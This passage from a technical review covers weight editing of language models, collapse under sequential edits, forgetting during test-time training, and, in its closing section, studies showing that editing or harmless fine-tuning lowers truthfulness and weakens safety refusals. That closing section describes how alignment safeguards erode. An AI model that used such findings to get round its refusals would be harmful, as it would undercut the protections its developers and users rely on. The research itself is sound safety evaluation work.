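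### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, assuming that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For 652 facts, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked. At the layer ROME normally uses, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

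The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. These figures need care because ROME scored above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other measures of success, other editors and GPT-2 XL. Even when Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

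The defence of tracing relies mainly on averages over many facts from Meng and colleagues' original paper. They edited GPT-2 XL at every combination of layer and token. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best at layer 18, within the range where tracing shows the strongest effects. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, an edit need not be made at the layer where the model already stores that fact. Hase and colleagues agree that tracing helped reveal the role of the subject's last token, and dispute only its use for choosing a layer.

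The two positions are compatible if tracing shows where information passes through a model and editing shows where an intervention can override it. The results of Holmov and colleagues support this reading, since an edit that works by sending an unusually strong signal to later layers doesn't need to be made where the model stores the old fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* examines how far a successful edit at some location supports the claim that the model represents a concept there. If an edit can override a fact from many layers, its success at one of them is weak evidence for that claim. Trial edits at several layers, scored on all four measures, are a better guide to choosing a layer than tracing the fact first.

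## Editing many facts in the same model

If a hospital's yearly revision of its drug list changed the limits of 300 drugs, the pharmacy could run ROME 300 times, each time on the weights left by the previous edit. This is called sequential editing, and with most editors it eventually ruins the model. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both adapt ROME's formula to handle many facts.

### Solving a batch of edits together

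The team behind ROME presented MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). As in ROME, gradient descent first finds, for each fact, a change to the model's internal state that produces the new answer. MEMIT then solves for all the facts at once. It puts their keys side by side in a matrix K and the missing parts of their values in a matrix E, and looks for the weight change Δ that minimises

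|ΔK − E|² + the sum of |Δk|² over keys from ordinary text

Setting the gradient to zero gives Δ(C + KKᵀ) = EKᵀ, where C is again the sum of kkᵀ over the ordinary keys. The solution is therefore

Δ = EKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

ROME requires the edited key to retrieve the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT only penalises any error in the retrieved value. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the major difference between the two methods. This looser constraint allows MEMIT to edit a whole batch of facts with one formula.

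The two-dimensional example from ROME shows the effect of the looser requirement. In that example, W was the identity matrix, C was diag(4, 1), and the edit had to raise the second output for the key (1, 1) by 2. MEMIT's formula gives Δ = [[0, 0], [0.22, 0.89]], which raises the output by only 1.11. The side effects shrink in the same proportion. Multiplying C by a constant sets the balance between installing edits and protecting other keys.

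MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, and *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the same formula for each layer. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits six layers, and *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 edits took about nine hours. The original paper stated that MEMIT could handle 100 times as many edits as other approaches while generalising well and leaving other facts unchanged. Later tests, including WikiBigEdit, were less favourable.

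### Protecting existing keys

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty on ordinary keys with a hard constraint. It breaks C down into perpendicular directions, measures how strongly the ordinary keys use each one, and removes those above a threshold from every edit. It then solves for the new facts in the remaining directions, with one penalty for disturbing earlier edits and another for the size of the change.

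In the example, the direction (1, 0) has strength 4 in C, so it is occupied at a threshold of 2, while (0, 1) is free. If the penalty on size is negligible, the change is Δ = [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. The table shows how far each method shifts the second output.

| Key | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), edited, should shift by 2 | 2 | 1.11 | 2 |
| (1, 0), common | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0 |
| (0, 1), rare | 1.6 | 0.89 | 2 |

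The common key now does not shift at all, but the rare key shifts by 2, compared with 1.6 under ROME. Protection has moved the disturbance onto keys that are rare or absent in the sample of ordinary text, which may include those of the pharmacy's own drugs. Protecting more directions would not solve this, because with a threshold below 1, both directions would be occupied and no edit would be possible.

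A second edit can also conflict with the first. Suppose the pharmacy notices that (0, 1) now returns (0, 3) and edits it back to (0, 1), still protecting (1, 0). Only one weight can produce that change, and the first edit relied on it, so the repair completely undoes the first edit. If the solver treats both edits as equally important, it sets the weight halfway between the two values, and both keys miss their targets by 1. A real layer has thousands of free directions, so such conflicts take longer to appear.

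### Early reports of collapse

Most early warnings about sequential editing date from 2024. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited facts from CounterFact into GPT-J one at a time with two methods, ROME and MEMIT, using 2,000 facts for MEMIT. With both methods, answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse, and the model forgot earlier edits until it collapsed. With MEMIT, the model forgot about a third as many edits as with ROME, and a single edit was less likely to disable it entirely.

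*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* summarises other work from that year. Gu, Xu and colleagues found that edits which improved factual accuracy often harmed reasoning and question answering. They proposed RECT, an editor that limits how far the weights move. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues reported that a few edits can make a model collapse. In another paper, they traced the collapse of models edited with ROME to excessively large weight changes.

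### Eleven methods, one edit after another

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing*, by Wanying Ren, Xin Song and colleagues, is the broadest of these tests. It compares nine editors that change or add weights, including ROME, MEMIT, RECT, AlphaEdit and WISE, with two methods that store edits outside the weights. One of these two, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), is plain retrieval. The comparison covers six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, though not every method was tested on every model.

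The edited models wrote out their answers, and a larger model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Its judgments matched people's in 96 per cent of 250 sampled cases. Many earlier tests gave the edited model the correct answer up to each token and scored only its prediction of the next token, which makes an edit look more successful than it is.

The main test used ZsRE, a set of factual questions. The percentages below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters after more than 1,000 successive edits.

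| | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RECT | 5.8 | 4.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

Locality is the percentage of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly. AlphaEdit reduced it from 14.3 to 8.4 per cent, a loss of about two-fifths of the correct answers. The final score is low partly because the unedited model's score was already low. The proportional loss was larger on two sets where the unedited model scored higher. Locality fell from 30.2 to 1.3 per cent on a set of invented changes to Wikidata facts, and from 56.7 to 20.0 per cent on ELKEN, where each edit describes an event.

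A stricter test compared answers to unrelated questions before and after editing, token by token. After sequential AlphaEdit edits, only 1.3 per cent of the answers stayed identical, and even with SCR only 46 per cent did. GRACE left all of them unchanged. An answer can still be correct if its wording changes.

Some methods also failed after fewer edits than others. The figures below give the reliability, in per cent, of three methods on the same model and dataset as the number of edits grew.

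| Edits | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 74 | 69 |

MEMIT worked about as well after 500 edits as after 20, but by 1,000 the model answered nothing correctly. The point of failure is uncertain, because in another of the paper's experiments a model with 500 MEMIT edits already scored zero. If the pharmacy added its 300 limits this way, a good score after the last one would be little guide to how many more edits the model could take.

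AlphaEdit's results also depend on the model and the settings. On the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, its sequential edits scored at or near zero with both settings tested. On Llama 3.1, raising the penalty on the size of the change from 1 to 10 increased reliability from 37 to 67 per cent.

### How fair the retrieval comparison is

SCR beat every weight-changing editor on average, but three of the paper's five authors had developed it. ZsRE also suits retrieval, because each stored fact closely resembles the question about it. Retrieval did poorly on the research abstracts in *MedKIT*, which lacked that close resemblance. SCR took about twice as long per answer as the edited model, but adding a fact took almost no time, compared with 14 seconds for each AlphaEdit edit.

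Ren, Song and colleagues also gave edited models the retrieved facts, to test whether editing and retrieval complement each other. Over the full set of edits, SCR alone scored 46 per cent on portability, while SCR combined with AlphaEdit scored 27 per cent, because the edits had made the model worse at reasoning from a fact in its prompt. SCR combined with MEMIT or ROME scored zero, so an organisation can't rely on retrieval to restore a model that has already collapsed.

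### Reasoning after a hundred edits

AlphaEdit best preserved the model's accuracy in mathematics. The tests used a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering. Its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was 53.5 per cent before editing and 53.1 per cent after 100 AlphaEdit edits. With ROME, it was 50.7 per cent after 10 edits and zero after 100. However, AlphaEdit lowered the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 28.8 to 24.8 per cent.

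The edits themselves worked less well in this model. AlphaEdit's reliability after sequential editing was 46 per cent, because the model's reasoning often led it away from the edited answer. One ROME-style test fact made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The edited model's output began with "Dagobert?", then described Eteocles as a king of the Franks and ended with Clovis I, which is neither the edited answer nor the true one. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, writing out intermediate steps usually helped a model apply an edit, but here it allowed older associations to return.

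### Weak directions

Ren, Song and colleagues propose a geometric reason for the damage. They recorded a layer's outputs on n = 100,000 ordinary inputs and split them into perpendicular directions. Each direction has a singular value σ, and the typical size of the outputs along it is σ/√n. If an edit shifts an output by c along that direction, the relative change is

R = √n × |c| / σ

In layer 30 of Llama 3.1, the largest σ was 4,922 and the smallest was 0.0000385. A shift of 0.001 is therefore less than a ten-thousandth of the typical size along the strongest direction, but about 8,000 times the typical size along the weakest. If successive edits push in the same direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits.

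The calculation assumes that the outputs are this uneven, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay the same as edits accumulate. The team found this unevenness in every model it examined. Single edits were mostly small, except in some layers of T5, an older design. Only the strongest directions stayed in place, and only briefly. With ROME, the ten strongest matched the originals closely after 10 edits (a cosine of 0.97) but hardly at all after 20 (0.27), when its edits also began to fail. The team takes this drift as a sign that the real damage exceeds the prediction.

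It is harder to show that a distorted direction leads to a wrong answer, because a very weak direction may carry nothing that the model uses. After one edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, R exceeded 1 in more than 99.9 per cent of directions in the measured layers from 5 to 30, yet the model still worked, so a large R cannot by itself explain collapse. Across the sequence of edits, reliability fell as R rose for MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86). This is weak support for the theory, because R and the number of failures could both rise with the number of edits without one causing the other. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. The paper calls the theory a falsifiable hypothesis and doesn't rule out that better regularisation could make weight editing work.

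### Regularisation instead of projection

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (October 2026) found that AlphaEdit's projection contributes little to protecting the model. In Llama 3, only a few dozen directions exceeded the projection's default threshold, so it left nearly every edit unchanged. Switching the projection off barely changed the results over the usual range of settings.

The penalty on the size of the change mattered far more. When the team made it very weak, the weight changes grew by many orders of magnitude from batch to batch and the edits failed. Lowering the threshold to protect more directions did help preserve neighbouring facts, but fewer edits succeeded, as expected from the two-dimensional example. That example therefore describes AlphaEdit's design better than its usual behaviour, which is closer to making small changes everywhere.

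FisherEdit, the method that the team built on this finding, penalises changes to some weights more than others:

penalty = λ × the sum over all edited weights of F × (change in the weight)²

F is the average squared gradient of the loss for that weight, measured on 1,000 exam questions before editing starts. The larger a weight's F, the more a small change to it alters the model's predictions. For small changes, half the sum approximates how far the model's output probabilities move from the originals (their KL divergence), if we ignore interactions between weights. If the two weights in the second row of the example had F values of 4 and 1, a small λ would give changes of 0.4 and 1.6, the same as ROME's. But unlike C, which applies equally to every row of the matrix, F is calculated separately for each weight.

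Yang and colleagues made about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. These are the percentages of tests in which Llama 3 assigned a higher probability to the desired answer than to the alternative.

| | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 48.0 | 47.6 | 52.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| FisherEdit | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |

With FisherEdit, perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. Its scores on six general tests also stayed stable, while AlphaEdit's fell on programming and GPQA. So although AlphaEdit preserved mathematical ability almost perfectly after 100 edits, that doesn't guarantee that other abilities will survive 1,000 edits.

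FisherEdit's advantage over AlphaEdit is small. In a repeat of the comparison with three random orderings of the edits, it led by 2.5 points on generalisation and 0.2 on locality. Its clearest benefit is faster setup. Before the first edit, AlphaEdit needed almost 11 hours to analyse 100,000 Wikipedia samples, while FisherEdit needed 18 minutes to measure F. Both then took between three and four minutes per 100 edits.

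These results don't refute Ren, Song and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues compared probabilities instead of written answers, so their 99.9 per cent isn't comparable with the earlier 69.5 per cent. They also had no retrieval baseline and no separate score for portability. On RippleEdits, where the locality questions concern other facts about the edited subject, FisherEdit scored 42 per cent with one model. This means the model preferred the newly edited answer to the correct one in more than half of those tests, as Ye and colleagues had found with ROME and MEMIT. AlphaEdit scored 33 per cent.

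The two papers also report different results for AlphaEdit on Mistral. It failed on version 0.1 in the first paper and reached 99.9 per cent reliability on version 0.3 in the second. The papers used different model versions, batches and scoring, so anyone who wants to use AlphaEdit should first test a sequence of edits on the exact model they plan to deploy.

### Edits stored outside the base weights

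Other editing methods leave the base weights unchanged, which avoids accumulating damage. These methods must recognise when an edit applies, and most of their weaknesses are in that step.

- SERAC keeps a list of edits. A trained classifier decides whether a question concerns one of them and, if so, passes it to a second model that answers according to the edit. Both the classifier and the second model need training.
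- GRACE stores internal states. When the model reaches a state close to a stored one, GRACE substitutes a state that leads to the new answer. Because it responds almost only to the original wording, its generalisation in the ZsRE test was 2.7 per cent, hardly above the unedited model's 2.4.
- WISE trains a copy of some weights as a side memory and sends questions about edited facts to it. It disturbs other answers little, but its edits become less reliable as they accumulate.

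Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, present a newer method of this kind, LKS. Software searches the prompt for the names of edited subjects, allowing for small spelling differences. If it finds one, a small network produces a new internal representation of that subject, and LKS inserts it in one middle layer. The rest of the model then runs as usual. The network is trained so that the model gives the new answer, gives it for reworded questions too, and keeps its predictions for other questions about the same subject.

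The team compared LKS with other editors on ZsRE, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Locality here is the share of unchanged answers to other questions about the edited subject.

| | Reliability, 1,000 edits | Reliability, 10,000 edits | Locality, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 79 | 38 | 17 |
| AlphaEdit | 94 | 12 | 2 |
| WISE | 69 | 45 | 74 |
| LKS | 100 | 98 | 74 |

LKS also kept almost all of the model's ability in mathematics, sentiment analysis and judging whether one sentence follows from another, even with 10,000 edits. MEMIT and AlphaEdit caused severe losses in all three with thousands of edits.

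MEMIT scored 79 per cent after 1,000 edits in the tests of Liu, Song and colleagues, but zero on the same model and dataset in those of Ren, Song and colleagues. Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap, but Liu's team also made the edits in one batch, whereas Ren's team made them one after another. If the pharmacy did use MEMIT for its 300 limits, it would do better to edit them all in one batch from the base weights, and to start again from the base weights at the next revision.

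The network in LKS takes up 64 megabytes, however many edits it holds. Training it for 1,000 edits took about 150 minutes, roughly as long as the other methods needed. The search for names slows down each answer. A locality of 74 per cent means that about a quarter of the answers to other questions about an edited subject changed, and on Mistral half of them did.

LKS depends on names, so an edit has no effect when a question describes a drug without naming it. *MedKIT* showed that a document store can fail on the same question, but LKS also requires retraining the network for a new limit.

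## What test-time training does to other abilities

A temporary update can harm only the answer or task it was made for, but damage from persistent updates can accumulate, as it does with sequential edits. If the pharmacy kept the adapter it had trained on a transferred patient's file and trained it further on each new file, any harm would carry over into every later answer.

### Image models on long streams

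Image researchers ran into this problem early, because a camera can produce an endless stream of pictures. Many of their methods build on Tent, which trains a network to be more confident by minimising the entropy of its predictions. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two ways the network can lower this entropy without learning anything about the images. The first is to inflate all its scores. If two classes have scores of 1 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 73 per cent. Doubling both scores raises this to 88 per cent and lowers the entropy from 0.58 to 0.37, but does not change the ranking. The second is to push every prediction towards one dominant class. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, observed that networks often end up predicting a single class for all images.

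Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested how common such failures are. They built streams of 7.5 million damaged photographs, ten times as long as the usual test, in which one kind of damage gradually gave way to another. They counted a method as collapsed once its accuracy fell below that of the same network without adaptation. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, for one standard network:

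| | Usual test | Long stream, easy | Long stream, medium | Long stream, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA resembles Tent but skips images that are too uncertain or too similar to earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. ETA showed no problems on the usual test, but on the long streams of medium difficulty it collapsed almost completely, to 1.1 per cent accuracy. RDumb, which is ETA with a reset to the original weights every 1,000 steps, reached 38.9 per cent, so the reset alone accounts for the difference.

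Resets sacrifice little accuracy here because ETA adapts quickly. Its accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then fell more slowly than it had risen. All the tested reset intervals, from 500 to 2,000 steps, gave nearly the same accuracy. On the hardest streams, however, EATA did better than RDumb with four of nine network designs, and with one of them RDumb ended slightly below the unadapted network. Press and colleagues also found that the weights grew very large only after accuracy had already collapsed, so monitoring their size would not catch a collapse early.

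CoTTA tries to prevent drift with a teacher, a second copy of the network whose predictions serve as training labels. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

With the usual β of 0.999, the original weights make up 37 per cent of the teacher after 1,000 updates and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their mistakes. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) trained a network with CoTTA's loss and an averaged teacher. Accuracy was 27.3 per cent over the standard sequence of image damage but 7.9 per cent when they repeated the sequence 20 times, compared with 18.0 per cent without adaptation. A teacher that never changed gave 28.8 per cent over the single sequence and 31.3 per cent over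 the 20 repetitions. In a test of the full CoTTA method, slower averaging (β = 0.9999) beat the fixed teacher over 20 repetitions but fell well below it over 100.

These studies scored each network on the images it was adapting to, so the damage they found was to the task the updates were meant to improve.

### Language models after a document or a domain

A few studies of language models have measured abilities that the training did not target. *Locas* (2026) had a small Qwen3 model memorise a whole book, then tested it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with the update still in place. A temporary LoRA adapter lowered the score from 60.4 to 59.8 per cent, and the paper's own form of added memory lowered it to 60.2. With a larger memory, the losses were 1.2 points for LoRA and 0.1 for the paper's method. Differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to rank the methods,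 but the results suggest that memorising one book does limited damage to general knowledge.

*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* used its method, TLM, to adapt an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to geography, agriculture, medicine or finance, then tested the model's mathematics on GSM8K. The model kept more of its ability when TLM trained LoRA adapters than when it updated all the weights. The paper attributes this to the small number of weights trained with LoRA. A model trained this way can also forget less because it has learned less, so the most useful comparison is between models that do equally well on the new domain.

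Other ways of training damaged mathematical ability far more, as in Saka's attempt to store facts. In the TLM experiments, the team's adaptation of EATA for text lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 77.6 to 0.3 per cent, even though the model was training on those same problems. A method that remains stable on long streams of images may therefore fail on text.

Models with fast weights can also lose ability during the extra training that prepares them to use those weights. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) compared four models before and after this preparation on five tests of knowledge and common sense. The average score rose slightly for two models, stayed the same for one and fell by about one point for Mistral 7B. Mistral lost 3.8 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, though the paper concludes that the method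 does not measurably reduce general ability. The test questions are short, so the scores probably reflect the preparation more than any weight changes from reading a long document.

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL, a method in which the model writes its own training text, on a sequence of updates rather than a single one. Performance on earlier tasks gradually declined as these self-edits accumulated. The researchers had not trained SEAL to retain what it had learned. They suggest that the model could also write test questions about each passage while the text is still in its prompt.

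### Training on the model's own output

A model that keeps learning while in use may train on its own output. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, measured the effect in three sizes of TTT-E2E, the fast-weight model of Tandon and colleagues. Each model processed 8,000 tokens of a book and then generated more than 100,000 tokens, taking a gradient step after every 1,024. The team measured its loss on later passages from the book at 15 points. In a control run, the model also processed its own output, but the team discarded the resulting updates.

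Keeping the updates raised the loss on human text, relative to the control, by 3.01 in the model labelled 125M, 6.00 in the 760M model and 0.40 in the 3B model. A rise of 3.01 multiplies perplexity by about 20, and a rise of 0.40 by about 1.5. As with the image models, a short test would have missed the problem, because the two runs stayed close over the first 16,000 tokens.

An ordinary model had the same weakness. When Luo and colleagues updated existing weights in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training on its own output raised the loss by 1.23. They detected no harm with a step size one-tenth as large. The same updates lowered the loss when the text was written by people.

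To find the cause, the team had an unchanged copy of the model write the training text. This removed more than 98 per cent of the damage in both models tested, even though the smaller model's weights moved further from their starting values than in the harmful run. The failure arose when the model being trained wrote the text, so that each update also changed the text for the next one. Neither machine-written text nor a large change in the weights was enough to cause it. By the end of the harmful run, the smaller model's output was almost entirely repetitive.

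A further experiment gave a saved copy of such degraded text to a model that had not written it. With the text in its prompt, the model's loss rose by 1.61, and also training on the text added another 2.27. The second increase comes from changes to the weights, so it can persist after the text is removed from the prompt.

The overlap rule from the two-weight predictor helps explain why a single update can be harmful. On average, an update on the model's own text improved its prediction of that text and worsened its prediction of the next human passage. The harm was greater when the gradients for the two texts were more strongly opposed, with rank correlations between −0.50 and −0.79.

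The damage was very uneven. Late in the streams, training on a passage raised the loss by 0.75 on average, but the median rise was only 0.006. All the large increases came from four of the 24 source texts, so a trial on a handful of streams could easily miss them. Replacing 33 of the 105 generated chunks with human text left about 6 per cent of the harm when the replacements were evenly spaced, and about 60 per cent when they were grouped together.

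Agents can fail in the same way. Luo and colleagues trained agents on their own actions in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, using two update sizes. At each size, two of the three agents that kept every update completed none of the 134 unseen tasks. Agents that kept only updates that passed a separate check completed 88 to 94 per cent of them.

### Why the training signal matters

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, yet it tends to preserve other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on answers from an outside source. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts, and in reinforcement learning the reward depended only on whether the model succeeded.

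Since the settings affect both learning and forgetting, the team trained dozens of models and compared each method's best trade-offs between the two. They measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning scored almost the same as before on these benchmarks, while those given supervised training scored substantially lower. The gap was widest when the new task was mathematics.

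Shenfeld and colleagues relate forgetting to how far the model's answers on the new task have moved. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the sum over possible answers of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the probability of an answer under the old model and q is its probability under the new one. The sum is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. The team averages the sum over prompts from the new task, so they need no data from older tasks.

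Two models can expand the pharmacy's shorthand equally accurately but prefer different wordings. Suppose a model can expand "rv48 lvl" in two correct wordings or misread it. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct wordings, so in the ideal case it raises their probabilities by the same factor. Supervised training favours whichever wording the annotator used.

| Answer | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
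|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, the model's usual wording | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Correct, the annotator's wording | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| KL from the old model | 0 | 0.58 | 1.47 |

Both trained models are right 98 per cent of the time, but the supervised one has moved much further from the original.

To test the idea, the team trained a small network to tell odd from even handwritten digits, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change explained only 34 to 58 per cent, consistent with Luo and colleagues' findings. When the team chose training labels that kept KL as small as possible, the network forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that forgetting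 depends more on the answers a model is trained to give than on the training method.

For the language models, KL explained 71 per cent of the variation. KL is therefore a useful warning sign for the pharmacy, which could compute it from its own notes. But a low value doesn't guarantee that other abilities are intact. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger shift causes more forgetting, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

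The failures Luo and colleagues observed are consistent with this result. In their harmful runs, no reward separated good outputs from bad, so the model trained on everything it wrote, including its mistakes and repetitions. TTRL's majority vote gives weaker protection than a reward based on known answers, because the vote comes from the model itself.

### Side effects that remain unmeasured

Many papers on test-time training report only whether the target task improved. Wang and colleagues, who study agents that train during a task, give success rates on household tasks and software issues but no scores for unrelated abilities. Without their filter, they found a large KL divergence in failed tasks, which might indicate forgetting. The missing scores matter little for their system because it discards each adapter after its task, but they would matter for anyone who kept the adapter.

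Published tests of persistent updates also leave much untested. The TLM team tested mathematics after adapting a model to a single domain and left adaptation across several domains to future work. The SEAL test tracked performance on earlier tasks from the same sequence of self-edits. Luo and colleagues mainly measured how well a model predicted more text from the same book, which doesn't show whether it could still do arithmetic or answer medical questions.

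None of these studies tracked a general-purpose model's wider abilities over weeks of persistent updates in real use. The language models in their forgetting tests had at most 8 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

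## Changes in refusals, honesty and values

An updated model may do as well as before in mathematics and medicine but answer a harmful request that it used to refuse, or repeat a popular falsehood that it used to reject. These are changes in propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Developers shape propensities mainly late in training, with examples of refusals and of honest, helpful answers. An update about doses or shorthand can change these tendencies even if its data are unrelated to refusals.

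### Truthfulness and toxicity after editing

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such changes after editing. They applied up to 1,000 successive CounterFact edits to the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They then tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, in which the model judges whether each of 940 statements is hateful.

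The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the chat version of Llama 2, which scored 30.2 on TruthfulQA and 51.8 on ToxiGen before editing. PMET is a variant of MEMIT, and MEND uses a second network that turns a gradient into an edit.

| | TruthfulQA, 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | ToxiGen, 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 29.1 | 25.0 | 29.7 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 51.4 |
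| MEMIT | 30.0 | 28.2 | 24.7 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 |
| PMET | 29.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 51.4 | 51.3 | 51.7 |
| MEND | 30.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 51.5 |

The scores reported by Li and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that even dozens of edits can compromise safety. After 50 ROME edits, the model's TruthfulQA score had fallen by five points, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had also fallen from 45 to 27 per cent. After 100 edits, it got fewer than one MMLU question in a thousand right, but its scores on both safety tests, TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, were almost back to where they started. Both tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, so a model that can no longer write a sentence still gets some questions right. Several ruined models scored exactly 43.3 or 56.7 per cent on ToxiGen. These two figures add up to 100, so each model probably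 gave the same verdict on every statement.

MEMIT provides better evidence. After 100 edits, the model's TruthfulQA score fell to 24.7 per cent, close to that of the ruined models, while its MMLU score hardly changed (from 45.2 to 44.9). The model seems to have become less truthful without losing its general knowledge. However, CounterFact edits install false statements, and true corrections might do less harm. Neither test measures refusals, and ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful text rather than whether it will write it.

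Edits can also damage a model's knowledge of some groups of people more than its knowledge of others. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) tested three editors on 3,516 changes to biographical facts, such as a person's citizenship or field of work, and examined the most effective one, MEMIT, in five models. The edited models were especially poor at retaining accurate knowledge about Asian, African and Middle Eastern people. MEMIT's formula may contribute, because it most strongly protects keys that are common in Wikipedia. A single locality score for all subjects would hide this difference between groups.

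Some researchers also use editing for safety, to make models less toxic. Such an edit needs the same checks as any other, since a change that stops harmful answers could also stop useful ones.

### Harmless training and weaker refusals

The first report that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals was *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Its team trained two chat models for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave the models harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. These are the percentages of requests that got a harmful answer:

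| | Before → after Alpaca | Before → after Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 → 31.8 | 4.5 → 23.9 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 0.3 → 16.1 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The starting rates differ between the columns because each dataset was used with its own system prompt. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, but extra epochs did not necessarily do so. Refusals of some kinds of requests, such as those about fraud, weakened more than some others. Both models are old, but the pharmacy's notes are no more harmful than the Alpaca data, so the pharmacy can't assume that training on harmless data will leave refusals intact.

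*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that briefly adapting a model to the user's prompt weakened refusals in several small models but barely weakened them in the largest ones tested. The prompts came from a safety test, so the result doesn't show what training on a patient's file would do.

### Replaying refusals during training

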